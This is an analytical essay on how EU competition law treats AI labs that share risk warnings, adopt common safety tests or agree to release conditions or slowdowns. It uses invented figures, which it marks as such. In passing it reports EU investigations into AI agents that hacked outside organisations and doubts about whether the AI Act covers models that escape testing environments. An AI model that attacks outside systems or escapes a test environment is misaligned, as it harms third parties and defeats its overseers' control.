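Schinkel would also have authorities focus on cartels and mergers that increase pollution. Marco Colino (2024), in *Antitrust's Environmental Footprint*, similarly suggests that the environment may benefit when authorities punish firms for colluding against green innovation. Authorities could pursue such cases and still permit a few well-designed agreements, though an authority with a small staff may have to choose between the two.

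## What carries over to AI safety agreements

Competition authorities that want to permit a few well-designed agreements on AI safety could start with agreements to share warnings and use common tests. Under these, each lab still decides what to build, what to charge and when to release it, so the sustainability precedents apply fairly directly. The AI Act already requires each lab to do part of the work alone, so what is left for them to agree on depends on the Act.

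### Safety duties that need no agreement

Article 55 of the AI Act sets fairly specific testing, security and reporting duties. Constantin notes that the tests must follow standardised protocols, the security duty covers physical infrastructure as well as the model, and incident reports must reach the AI Office "without undue delay". The EU simplified the Act in summer 2026 but did not change these duties.

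A code of practice spells the duties out. Signing it is voluntary, but a lab can show that it complies with the Act by following the code. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the code's eighth commitment requires a lab to allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The lab must describe the allocation in its safety framework and give those responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. These four responsibilities closely resemble the four layers of control in the White House accord of September 2026. A lab that already follows the code would probably have to change little to honour the accord, and would not need its rivals' agreement.

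| Measure | What each lab must already do | What an agreement could add |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test adversarially under standardised protocols | The same minimum tests at every lab, with comparable results |
| Incidents | Report serious ones to the AI Office | Warnings to other labs, including about near misses |
| Security | Protect the model and its infrastructure | Details of attacks as they happen |
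| Internal control | Allocate four risk responsibilities, if it follows the code | Very little |

Labs that test as the law requires are not colluding, even if they all do the same thing. To defend an agreement on common tests, they would have to show that the tests go substantially beyond Article 55 of the AI Act, or reach its goal faster or more cheaply. The cost argument is plausible. If five labs would otherwise each spend €10 million (an invented figure) designing their own tests, one shared design would save them up to €40 million in total.

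The AI Act gives labs less protection from competition law when they warn each other, because Article 55 requires them to report incidents to the AI Office but not to other labs. When firms can choose what to share with rivals, the European Commission still applies Article 101 TFEU and expects them to share no more than the regulation requires.

The Act's reach is also uncertain. The EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that hacked outside organisations, and Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports doubts about whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment. If it does not, an agreement could add safeguards for models still under test that the law lacks. This argument no longer holds if the Commission interprets the Act broadly or legislators extend it.

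### Sharing warnings about risks

The supplier databases that the Commission permits are a good model for sharing warnings about outside threats. Labs could jointly list attack methods, corrupted training data and accounts that criminals use, and each lab would decide for itself what to block.

In an example even closer to AI safety cooperation, the European Commission describes a brand owner who finds counterfeit goods on a social media platform and asks the platform to share the seller's name, email address and IP address with other platforms. The Commission sees no restriction by object, and thinks the information is unlikely to be commercially sensitive. A lab does much the same when it bans a customer for seeking instructions to culture a dangerous pathogen and then passes the account details to other labs. Data protection law would still limit which personal details it could send.

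AI labs could measure their own progress the way the washing machine makers did, through an independent consultant who releases only the previous year's totals. If five labs had 3, 11, 0, 6 and 5 serious incidents in a year, the consultant would publish only the total, 25, and people could see whether the industry was getting safer. But last year's total does not help a lab that is under attack today, so labs need something like the database for threats as well as a consultant to track their own performance.

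The body that collects the labs' data has to be independent. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, note that AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy, broke competition law by helping to run a chemicals cartel, although it did not sell chemicals. Totals also reveal more when there are few firms. If five labs have 25 incidents in total, a lab that had 11 knows that the other four had 14 between them. The Commission warns that even aggregated data can help firms collude in a small, stable market.

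### Where a warning becomes commercially sensitive

The European Commission treats information as commercially sensitive if a firm in a competitive market would protect it to keep its position. Examples include the firm's costs, capacity, customers and plans. General, non-confidential technical matters, including standards and health and safety, usually fall outside this category. An exchange of sensitive information restricts competition by object if the information can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way the participants will change their conduct on the market.

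The European Commission's examples of information exchanges that can break competition law include telling competitors about future product characteristics that matter to consumers, an example it takes from the diesel emissions case. The capabilities of an unreleased model fit that description well. A lab that emailed its rivals the test scores of its next model could be breaking the law even if nobody changed their plans as a result.

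| Subject | Probably safe to share | Probably commercially sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| Attack on a model | How the attack works and how to block it | Which customers it affected and what the fix costs to run |
| Dangerous capability | Test results for a model already on sale | Test scores of an unreleased model |
| Incident | What went wrong and how to prevent it | How it changed the lab's product plans |
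| Release date | A date already announced to customers | A planned date, or an offer to wait if others wait |
| Computing power | Industry totals from an independent collector | The capacity a lab has booked for its next model |

Hua and Belfield single out computing power because it is a large part of a lab's costs. They also consider it risky for a lab to give competitors a "heads-up" before a release so that the competitors can raise safety concerns. The notice reveals the lab's plans, and the discussion could turn into an agreement to delay. They suggest sending the material to an independent body that reviews it against published criteria.

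The lab that receives a heads-up is at risk too. If it stays in the market, an authority can presume that it used the information, unless it publicly distanced itself or reported the disclosure. Publishing plans does not always remove the risk. The European Commission advises firms to avoid publicly announcing strategic steps that depend on what their competitors do, which could include a chief executive's promise in a blog post to hold a model back if others do the same.

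Warnings are hardest to share when they concern a model that nobody outside the lab has seen. Suppose a lab finds that its next model can break into a common type of hospital software. It can safely tell the software's maker and the public security agencies, because they do not compete with it. But telling rival labs that their own models may soon be able to do this would reveal how strong its model is. An independent body could pass on the warning without naming the lab, although with only five labs the others might guess which one it was. The lab could also send the warning to a "clean team" at each rival, a small group of staff who take no part in commercial decisions and must keep the information secret.

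Under the Commission's guidance on medical shortages, makers of essential medical products may exchange more than aggregated data if this is strictly necessary to deal with a shortage. They must document the exchange, avoid discussing prices, and stop as soon as the shortage is no longer an urgent threat. Labs could write similar terms into an agreement in advance for emergencies, such as the days after an AI agent starts attacking computers outside the lab.

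Some sensitive information loses its value with time. In past cases the Commission has treated data about individual firms as historical once it was more than a year old. Labs release new models every few weeks or months, so a year may be longer than necessary for their data, but the Commission decides case by case when data counts as historical.

A sharing scheme can also harm the labs it leaves out. If the largest labs learn of every new attack within an hour and a small competitor learns a month later, customers have good reason to avoid the small one. The Commission addresses this by calling for access on fair, objective, transparent and non-discriminatory terms. The scheme may charge a fee and require members to contribute information of their own. It could presumably also require members to be able to keep the shared information confidential, as long as it applied that rule to everyone.

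Labs already seem cautious. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025, and suggests that fear of regulators may explain this. The choice was sensible under EU law because customers could already see what those models did, but such tests find dangerous capabilities only after the public has them.

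### A testing standard for five labs

Suppose five labs agree that before releasing any model above a certain capability level, each will run the same minimum tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. An independent body repeats some of the tests and publishes whether each lab ran the required ones. Each lab decides alone what to do with the results. All figures here are invented. The labs together have 70% of the market, each releases four such models a year, and the tests cost €6 million per model, or €24 million a year for each lab.

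| Lab | Market share | Yearly revenue | Cost of tests as share of revenue | Cost per €20 monthly subscription |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | €7.0 billion | 0.3% | €0.07 |
| B | 18% | €4.5 billion | 0.5% | €0.11 |
| C | 12% | €3.0 billion | 0.8% | €0.16 |
| D | 8% | €2.0 billion | 1.2% | €0.24 |
| E | 4% | €1.0 billion | 2.4% | €0.48 |
| All five | 70% | €17.5 billion | 0.7% | €0.14 |

The labs can meet the first five conditions of the soft safe harbour by designing the agreement carefully:

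1. They must draft the standard openly and let every interested developer take part, including those that give their models away. They should not publish the test questions, because developers could train models on the answers and criminals could learn from them. The independent body could keep the questions and test any developer's model on the same terms.
2. They must not oblige outsiders to comply, even indirectly. If one of the labs also rents out computing power, it could not refuse to host a competitor's untested model.
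3. They may bind themselves to the tests, but each must be free to test more and to publish better results.
4. They may exchange only the sensitive information that the standard needs. Each lab would send its results to the independent body, and its rivals would learn only that it had run the tests.
5. A developer that stayed out at first must be able to join later without worse terms.

Whether the labs qualify depends on the last condition. Their 70% market share is far above the 20% limit, so they qualify only if the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality.

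The price increase would not be much of a problem. If the labs passed on the whole cost, subscriptions would rise by 0.7% on average, and in the Commission's example of the clothing label, an estimated rise of at most 1.5 to 2% did not count as appreciable. Lab E would need to add 48 cents a month to cover its costs, but Lab A would need to add only 7 cents, so Lab E would probably earn less instead of charging that much. This does not harm subscribers directly, but small labs could fairly complain that the standard protects the large ones. If the five labs shared the cost in proportion to revenue, Lab E would pay about €7 million a year instead of €24 million.

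Quality is more difficult, because tests delay better models. Suppose each new model is worth €5 a month more to a subscriber than the previous one, and the tests delay it by two weeks. The subscriber loses about €2.33 on each release. With four releases a year, that comes to €9.33, or nearly 4% of a €240 annual subscription. This is more than five times the price effect, and an authority might well call it significant. If the lab ran most of the tests alongside its other preparations, so that they added only two days, the loss would fall to about €1.33 a year, or roughly half a per cent.

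A shared testing standard probably qualifies for the safe harbour if the tests fit into the time a lab would spend preparing the model anyway, but may not if they add weeks. Testing that Article 55 of the AI Act already requires does not count against the agreement, because it would happen without one. The labs should agree on tests but not on a fixed number of days, since the Commission could treat a common waiting period as a limit on output or technical development, which would put the agreement outside the safe harbour.

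If the labs failed this condition, an authority would assess the agreement individually, considering what alternatives customers have. cep's *Competition in GenAI Updated Assessment* finds that the market for the large models underlying AI services has become more competitive than expected, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others competing and open-source models offering viable alternatives. Subscribers who disliked waiting could switch to a developer outside the standard. This helps the labs legally but weakens the safety argument for the agreement, because a criminal could switch too.

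### If safety does not count as sustainability

The soft safe harbour is available only if AI safety is a sustainability objective, which is doubtful. Otherwise the labs would have to rely on the same guidelines' chapter on technical standards, which differs in several ways.

| | Sustainability standards | Technical standards |
|---|---|---|
| May the agreement bind participants? | Yes, if they can go further | The standard should be voluntary |
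| Market share | At most 20%, unless prices and quality hold up | No fixed limit |
| Access | Effective and non-discriminatory | Effective, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms |

The first row matters most. The European Commission says an agreement that binds members to make only products that meet a technical standard is much more likely to harm competition, and in some circumstances could restrict it by object. It adds that making a standard compulsory for an industry is in principle not indispensable. The five labs could therefore recommend the tests to each other and to others, but should not bind each other to run them.

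A recommendation can still be effective. In one of the Commission's examples, food manufacturers with 70% of sales agree on recommended fat levels while a publicly funded campaign warns people about fat. The Commission expects all the manufacturers to follow the recommendation but thinks the agreement is unlikely to restrict competition, because they still compete on price and taste and may start competing to offer the least fat. If it did restrict competition, the health benefits would probably justify the restriction. This justification carries over less well to AI, because lower-fat food benefits the people who eat it, while the tests mostly protect people who may not use the model.

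The AI Act can require testing, which the labs cannot safely require of each other. Each lab already has to test under standardised protocols, so a recommended set of tests would give it a convenient way to comply. Hua and Belfield similarly expected non-binding standards from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation of companies, academics and campaign groups, to have a large effect on the market. They advised the Partnership to publish a clear procedure for setting standards and to explain how it considers outside comments.

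The Commission also warns against technical requirements that exclude a competitor without good reason. In its example, the members of a standards body write a safety standard that excludes a new entrant's product even though it performs equally well. Labs could do this by accident. If their tests required a model to run on its developer's own servers, they would exclude every model that users download and run themselves, even one with equally good safeguards.

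Giving one body the exclusive right to test compliance can restrict competition too. The Commission accepts this for a limited time if the body needs to recover large start-up costs, and expects fees to be reasonable and in proportion to the cost of testing. Tests for biological weapons may need an exclusive tester because few organisations can be trusted with the questions. The Commission does not discuss that reason, so the labs would have to make the argument themselves.

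### Features that recur in cleared agreements

The agreements that European authorities have cleared share several features, and labs could copy all of them.

| Feature | Precedent | In an AI testing standard |
|---|---|---|
| Open membership | Carmakers' patent licensing group | Any developer can join |
| Freedom to do better | Washing machines | Labs can run harder tests and advertise the results |
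| Independent verification | The washing machine makers' consultant | An outside body repeats some of the tests |
| End date | Indicative wine prices, two years | The agreement lapses after perhaps 18 months unless the labs renew it |
| No price terms | Living wages for banana workers | Each lab decides whether to pass on the cost |
| No pressure on outsiders | Washing machines, where others could still sell inefficient models | Nobody asks cloud companies to refuse untested models |

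Not every cleared agreement had every feature. The Bundeskartellamt tolerated a common payment in the Tierwohl scheme for several years while pressing the scheme to drop it. The features are also not enough on their own. The Chicken of Tomorrow left supermarkets free to sell better chicken and set their own prices, but the Dutch authority still opposed it because shoppers would have lost more than they gained. Good design reduces the harm an agreement does, but the firms still need a benefit that makes up for the harm that remains.

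An end date is probably more useful in an AI safety agreement than it was in the washing machine agreement. A test that is demanding today may be trivial for next year's models, and labs that kept using it could claim to be safe on very weak evidence. Having to renew the agreement would make labs update the tests and would give newcomers another chance to shape them.

### Legal techniques for an AI rule

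Authorities and legislators have used six techniques to make room for sustainability agreements.

| Technique | Who could adopt it for AI | What it would protect | What it would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The Commission | In practice, any lab that follows them against a Commission fine | Drafting time, and courts may disagree |
| Guidance letter | The Commission, at the labs' request | The applicants against fines | Disclosure of the plan, with no deadline for an answer |
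| Tolerance | The Commission or a national authority | Participants against that authority | Little precedent for other labs |
| Sandbox | A country with a law like Greece's | Participants against that authority during a trial | Staff to supervise it, and some harm if the trial goes badly |
| Presumption of fair share | The Commission or the Council, to have effect across the EU | Every agreement that qualifies, in court as well | Some customers might pay more and gain too little |
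| Statutory exclusion | Nobody, without a Treaty basis | Everything within its terms | Customers would lose the fair share condition |

Information sharing would benefit most from guidelines. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter labs from cooperating even when the benefits are demonstrable. A few worked examples, such as a lawful jailbreak warning and an unlawful shared release calendar, would reduce that fear without requiring any lab to approach a competition authority. Labs in Europe already have more guidance than those in the United States, where the antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. Felstead wants them reinstated with explicit safe harbours for AI safety research.

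The testing standard is better suited to a guidance letter, because the answer depends on details such as how long the tests take. The question is novel, and a public answer would help other developers.

One national authority's tolerance would be less useful to labs that sell the same service in 27 EU countries, though its reasoning might persuade the other authorities. A supervised trial would suit a testing standard, because labs can drop the standard in a day if it delays releases too much. However, the Greek sandbox currently covers only sustainable development, and a trial in one country would have to involve models that the labs release everywhere at once.

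A presumption of fair share like Austria's cannot help if only one Member State adopts it. The closest equivalent at EU level is a block exemption, a regulation declaring that a category of agreements normally meets all four conditions. The Commission has one for research agreements, and a 1971 Council regulation allows it to adopt one for agreements on standards. Unlike a guidance letter, a block exemption protects firms in court. But the Commission would have to define the category before it had handled any AI safety agreement, and a mistake in the definition would affect every lab.

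The farm exclusion would be the most attractive model for the labs, but the Treaty allows it only for agriculture. The French winegrowers relied on this exclusion, so Wolters Kluwer's *Main Developments in Competition Law and Policy 2025* goes too far in presenting the Commission's opinion on their case as practical guidance on Article 101 and a sign of a more flexible approach.

American legislators have more freedom, because the US ban is a statute. Felstead proposes copying the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets firms exchange information about cyber threats for security purposes without breaking antitrust law. Congress could also amend an act on joint research, which limits successful plaintiffs to their actual losses instead of three times that amount but currently excludes agreements that restrict output.

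The EU's legislators cannot exempt AI from Article 101 in this way, but they can make the conduct compulsory. If they amended the AI Act to require labs to report specified threats and the AI Office to pass them on without naming the source, the labs would not need an agreement. But the labs would lose control over what they shared and when, and the AI Office would need enough expert staff to relay a warning within hours.

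## Where the comparison with the environment fails

Labs that share warnings or run common tests can still release a model whenever they like. They would give up part of that freedom under a release condition or a joint slowdown, much as the washing machine makers gave up selling class E machines. But the authorities that cleared such agreements relied on facts about pollution and household goods that often do not hold for AI.

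Two hypothetical agreements make the comparison easier. In the first, a release condition, five labs promise not to release a model that gives usable help with biological weapons until safeguards block that help, and an outside body does the testing. In the second, a slowdown, the same labs promise to wait 90 days before releasing any model much stronger than their last.

A release condition can easily turn into a slowdown. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) describes a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on any model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. It also notifies the other developers, who stop work on similar models until the first developer has dealt with the danger. The scheme would be close to a release condition if only the developer that failed had to stop, but it is a slowdown because the others must stop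 too.

### A benefit nobody has measured

In 2000 the Commission estimated the benefit by multiplying tonnes of pollution by a price per tonne. The method was rough, but engineers can measure what a power station emits, and the highest estimate (€363 million) was only 1.6 times the lowest (€230 million). The benefit of slowing AI development is a smaller chance of a disaster that has never happened, so it can't be measured in the same way.

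One way to approach such a benefit is to ask how large it would have to be:

least reduction in risk needed = cost of the delay ÷ loss avoided

The fair share condition concerns customers, so the calculation can start with one subscriber. If a stronger model is worth €5 a month more to that person, a 90-day wait costs them €15. With 10 million subscribers in the EU, the total is €150 million, as in the Austrian example. All the figures here are invented, though governments do value a life at a few million euros when deciding which roads to make safer.

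| What the subscriber would lose in a disaster | Value | Least reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity and banking for some weeks | €1,500 | 1 in 100 |
| Several years' income | €150,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Life | €3 million | 1 in 200,000 |

The last threshold is very low, which is the best argument for a slowdown. A subscriber should accept the wait if they think it cuts their risk of being killed by even 1 in 200,000.

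But the labs would have to show that the wait achieves that much. This depends on how likely the model is to kill the subscriber if released at once, and on how much of that risk 90 days of safety work removes. Suppose the work removes a twentieth.

| Risk of death without the wait | Reduction from the wait | Value to the subscriber | Compared with the €15 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20,000 | €150 | Ten times as much |
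| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200,000 | €15 | The same |
| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 20 million | €0.15 | A hundredth |

Informed people disagree about the risk from AI by at least this much, and there is no record of past disasters to settle the disagreement. The same agreement therefore passes easily or fails badly depending on whose estimate the judge accepts. The ratio of benefits to costs for the washing machines was also uncertain, but only between about 1 and 7.

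It is uncertain even whether slowing AI development would improve safety, whereas avoiding a tonne of sulphur dioxide never makes the air dirtier. Felstead quotes a warning from Anthropic that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe".

The European Commission expects firms to show how their agreement produces the benefit, and Hua and Belfield identify this causal link as the hard part. Labs would need evidence that racing makes AI less safe, whereas competition law generally assumes that rivalry leads to better products, including safer ones. Felstead argued in 2025 that competition may lead labs to sacrifice safety for the next product. That is plausible, but it is an argument about incentives, and an authority could not use it to calculate the size of the benefit.

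A release condition is easier to defend than a slowdown because testers can measure part of its benefit. If a model gives usable answers to 40 out of 100 dangerous requests without safeguards and to 1 out of 100 with them, the safeguards remove nearly all of that help. Nobody would know how many people would have made such requests, or how many would have succeeded. The labs would still have a much stronger case than for a slowdown, where they would have to argue that unspecified work in the next 90 days will make the world safer.

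### What customers could still buy

After the washing machine agreement, shoppers could still choose from roughly 1,000 models, and the European Commission found that these provided the same service with less pollution.

In a slowdown, the labs withhold models that do not exist yet or exist only inside one company. Customers keep the older models, but nobody outside the lab can say how much less those can do. The €5 a month above is therefore as much a guess as the estimate of the risk. Researchers could describe two chickens to Dutch shoppers and ask them to choose, but they cannot describe next spring's model with any confidence. If that model turned out to be worth €50 a month, every threshold in the first table would be ten times higher. Some of the loss would also fall on people who are not customers, such as patients who miss out on a drug because researchers found it three months later.

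The release condition resembles the washing machine agreement more closely. Customers would get the same model with safeguards, and a lab whose safeguards already worked would not have to wait. If adding safeguards took three weeks, a subscriber would lose about €3.50. Some customers, such as biologists whose legitimate questions the safeguards also block, would lose more, and the labs would have to count that loss.

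A slowdown also affects what labs mainly compete on. When the Commission updated the washing machine example in 2023, it concluded that enough competition would remain because makers could still compete on price and innovation. Labs that slow down together would have to show that they still compete vigorously on something else, perhaps the price and reliability of the models they already sell.

The labs could point out that the Commission accepts a temporary loss of competition if competition afterwards is unaffected. In its example, competitors temporarily limit production of a product with an unsustainable ingredient so that they can introduce a sustainable substitute. A single 90-day wait to install better safeguards is fairly similar, but it could easily affect later competition. If the second-placed lab was about to overtake the leader, the agreement would protect the leader for three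 months, and the challenger would lose revenue that might have paid for its next model.

### Limits on output and technical development

The washing machine makers replaced each model they withdrew with a better one, so they did not directly cut output. A slowdown in AI development would limit output without providing a replacement. The soft safe harbour excludes agreements that limit output, so the labs could not use it even if AI safety counted as sustainability.

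A slowdown agreement would cut the supply of new models to zero for 90 days. Labs might answer that it does not limit output, since each could still sell as many subscriptions as it liked during that time, but those subscriptions would cover only the old models.

The release condition looks more like a standard, because a lab that meets it can sell without limit. The comparison depends on whether labs can meet the condition. About 90% of washing machines sold already met the makers' minimum, and the technology was available to everyone. A condition that at least some labs could meet with existing safeguards would be comparable. If the labs instead required proof that nobody could ever misuse a model, no model would pass, and the condition would in practice ban new models.

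The car emissions decision is a harder precedent for a slowdown, because the Commission fined the carmakers for limiting technical development.

The labs could reasonably reply that the carmakers held back exhaust cleaning, the part of the technology that protected the public, while the labs would hold back capability to do more for safety. The difference matters for an exemption, because the carmakers had almost no public benefit to offer and the labs would at least claim a large one. It helps much less with classification, because the Treaty's ban covers agreements that limit technical development, with no exception for technology that might be dangerous, and capability is what the labs' customers pay for.

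The labs could also argue that their safety aim entitles them to an examination of the slowdown's effects. But under a footnote in the guidelines, the pursuit of such an aim "should not however be uncertain". A 90-day wait alone would probably fail this test, because the labs could spend the time training the next model. They would have a better case if the agreement listed the safety work each lab must do and an outside evaluator confirmed that the work was done.

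If a judge still found a restriction by object, the labs could rely only on Article 101(3). They might also infringe the ban on the day they agreed, even if none of them had a model ready to delay, just as the carmakers infringed it without ever adopting a uniform tank.

Hua and Belfield advise labs to cooperate as early as possible, because an agreement removes the most competition when two firms are each close to launching a product and few other viable rivals remain. That is difficult for safety agreements, since testers can find a dangerous capability only once a model has it. By the time a lab has good evidence that it should wait, it is usually close to a release.

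### Rivals outside the agreement

The washing machine market was also concentrated, so high market shares alone do not set AI apart. The six largest makers sold about two-thirds of the machines in the European Economic Area. A few labs lead in AI, and according to Bologa's *AI Antitrust* (2026), regulators on both sides of the Atlantic are investigating the danger of monopoly in key parts of the industry. Those investigations may make authorities more suspicious of a pact, but they have approved one in a concentrated market before.

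The larger difference is how much harm outsiders can do. Imports made up only 5 to 7% of washing machine sales. Even if a maker outside the agreement kept selling class E machines, the makers inside still achieved nearly all of the planned savings, because each machine adds separately to the total pollution. But if four AI labs withhold a model that could help someone build a biological weapon and a fifth sells one, an attacker can still get that help from the fifth.

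Many possible outsiders are also beyond the reach of the agreement and perhaps of European law. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected in August 2026 that requiring approval before release would "handicap the U.S. relative to China, which will not adopt the same constraints", as Fortune (2026) reports. Fortune's columnist replied that San Francisco regulates its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. That reply is fair for a law, which applies to every restaurant in the city, but a private pact among five restaurants would not bind the others.

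If the nearest developer outside the slowdown is six months behind, one 90-day wait halves the labs' lead and a second removes it. Any further wait would mainly affect who releases the dangerous model first. The labs would lose less of their lead if outsiders depend on copying them, because outsiders would then slow down too, but nobody can be sure how much they depend on it.

A slowdown therefore needs wide participation to work, but wide participation makes it harder to exempt. Hua and Belfield call this a catch-22, because when more of the serious rivals stay outside, it is easier to show that competition survives, and the agreement slows the race less. They suggest that labs slow the race substantially but leave some viable competitors. The washing machine makers needed this compromise less, because they could all join and still compete on price, brand and every feature except the agreed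 minimum.

Standards also go out of date much faster in AI. At the rate of improvement from 1978 to 1994, a washing machine's electricity use would have taken about 22 years to halve, so a threshold could stay useful for the four years of the agreement. Felstead cites a finding by the AI evaluator METR that the length of software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, the tasks would be about 1.7 times as long after a 90-day wait, eight times as long after a year, and about 4,100 times as long after four years.

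A release condition stays useful longer if the labs define it by its result, such as blocking help with biological weapons, than if they define it by a test score. The washing machine makers similarly set a limit on electricity use and left the engineering to each firm. But the labs would still have to replace the tests every few months, and each revision would lead rivals to discuss their unreleased models again.

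### Who would benefit

Under the Commission's overlap rule, benefits to society count only as far as they reach the customers who bear the harm. AI safety may satisfy this rule more easily than climate policy. A pandemic or a collapse of the power grid would hit the labs' subscribers along with everyone else, so they would gain from a safer model even if they cared nothing for strangers or later generations. The guidelines accept customers who "form part of the group of beneficiaries". The harm might also come soon, which would make preventing it count for more. At a discount rate of 5% a year, €100 of damage avoided in two years counts as about €91 today, compared with €23 if it is avoided in thirty years.

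The Commission is wary of widely dispersed benefits, and avoiding a global disaster would benefit people everywhere. Only about one person in eighteen lives in the EU, and fewer still subscribe to a frontier model.

How much this matters depends on the size of the benefit to each person. Suppose the slowdown reduces everyone's risk by an amount worth €5 a head:

| Whose benefit counts | People | Benefit | Compared with the €150 million cost |
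|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribers in the EU | 10 million | €50 million | Fails |
| Everyone in the EU | 450 million | €2.25 billion | 15 times the cost |
| Everyone in the world | 8 billion | €40 billion | More than 250 times the cost |

The agreement fails under the Commission's rule, although its benefits to humanity would far exceed its cost. But if the reduction in risk were worth €20 to each subscriber, the subscribers' own benefit would cover the cost, and the labs would not need to count benefits to anyone else. The overlap rule therefore decides the outcome only when the reduction is worth something, but less than €15, to each subscriber. Labs could also show that subscribers would willingly pay for other people's safety. If other people's safety were worth another €10 to each subscriber, the agreement in the table would just break even.

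The middle row corresponds roughly to the British exception, under which climate agreements can count benefits to all consumers in the United Kingdom. An equivalent exception for AI in the EU would allow many agreements to qualify without counting benefits to anyone outside the EU. The main obstacle is therefore the rule that excludes benefits to Europeans outside the relevant market, rather than the fact that most of the people protected live outside the EU.

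Some of the benefit of a release condition goes directly to customers. A company that buys an AI agent gains if the safeguards also stop the agent from deleting the company's files or attacking a supplier's computers, and the Commission would count this like any other improvement in quality. Customers gain little themselves when a safeguard stops someone else from making a weapon, so labs would do well to present evidence for the two kinds of benefit separately.

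### The authority behind the aim

When the Commission exempted the washing machine agreement, it cited the Treaty's environment article, which called for correcting environmental harm at source. The Treaty on European Union now includes sustainable development among the EU's aims, and the 2023 guidelines also refer to the UN's sustainable development goals and the EU's aim of no net greenhouse gas emissions from 2050. Binding rules, such as the EU's cap on emissions, support these aims.

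AI safety has some legal and political support in the EU, but less than environmental protection. The AI Act imposes duties on developers of the riskiest general-purpose models. The Treaty also requires the EU to ensure a high level of health protection in all its policies, and an agreement to prevent an engineered pandemic could invoke that requirement. Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament in September 2026 that the EU would bring AI labs together to discuss how public authorities can help them pace frontier AI development (Stanciuc 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). Article 101 would still apply to any common pace the labs agreed on at such a meeting.

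The Treaty provisions carry less legal weight than they may appear to. Galli and Santoni argue that they give competition authorities a constitutional basis for considering sustainability, but that the structure of Articles 101 and 102 still limits how far they can do so. The Dutch power companies failed even though a national energy agreement supported them.

Public targets matter because they help to put a price on an agreement's benefit, as the Dutch ceiling on nitrogen oxides did in the coal case. No government has set a ceiling on the risk from a frontier model. A lab cannot easily cite the threshold it chose for itself under the Seoul commitments as evidence of what the public values.

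Governments could close part of this gap without changing antitrust law. Nuclear regulators already use numerical targets for acceptable risk. If the EU adopted one for AI, a competition authority could ask how much an agreement helps labs meet it and what the same improvement would cost by other means. The labs' estimates of the risk would still be uncertain, but the labs would no longer set the target themselves.

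### How much careful design could help

People who think AI labs can reconcile safety agreements with competition law mostly propose changing the agreements. Hua and Belfield would prefer each lab to slow down on its own, since a truly independent decision falls outside Article 101. They warn labs not to contact competitors to persuade them to do the same. If labs must cooperate, they suggest moving staff from capability work to safety work instead of shutting down projects, and combining complementary skills. That can save money, which is easier to prove than a reduction in risk.

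This is sound legal advice, but it leaves out much of the purpose of a slowdown. Felstead points out that a 2023 open letter asking all labs to pause for six months attracted tens of thousands of signatures but led no lab to pause, since none could be confident that the others would follow. Anthropic has said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Such a pause needs commitments, notices, verification and consequences for breaking the promise, and Felstead observes that these features also help to prove an anticompetitive agreement.

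The Commission counts monitoring in favour of a sustainability standard, but in an agreement to slow AI development, monitoring would reassure each lab that no rival was about to release a better model. Members of a cartel want the same kind of assurance from each other. Felstead considers a version in which each lab signs a separate contract with a common auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. This version is easier to defend, but one lab failing a test would still stop another lab's product.

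Felstead also suggests that judges might be more lenient with a monitored pause triggered by a failed test, because the dangers are catastrophic and fall mostly on people outside the transaction. The argument concerns American law. In the EU, it could help justify such a pause under Article 101(3), but a judge would still need evidence of the benefit.

Several of the differences seem to be matters of degree. Washing machine makers also had high market shares, the Commission's pollution figures were also rough, and labs can revise a standard that quickly becomes outdated. Public backing for AI safety is thin, but legislators can add to it. The loss of choice from a release condition is also a matter of degree, as long as labs can meet the condition with existing safeguards. A well-designed release condition could therefore rely on the washing machine precedent, although the labs would have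 to prove more than the makers did in 2000.

Other differences are more fundamental, and they mostly affect the slowdown. Its benefit depends on a probability that nobody has measured, and it is unclear whether a slowdown would help or hurt. The labs would restrict innovation itself, while the washing machine makers restricted one feature of a familiar product. One determined outsider could undo the benefit entirely. Neither better drafting nor an authority's declaration that AI safety counts as sustainability would solve these problems.

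A law could remove some of these obstacles. Felstead notes that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute required developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold. One of the experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also preferred regulation in advance, arguing that the major developers had already shown they lack the incentive to prevent the risks themselves. A European law could bind every developer that sells in the EU, including those that would never sign a pact. Legislators would face the same unknown probability as the labs, but they could act without proving that each subscriber benefits overall.
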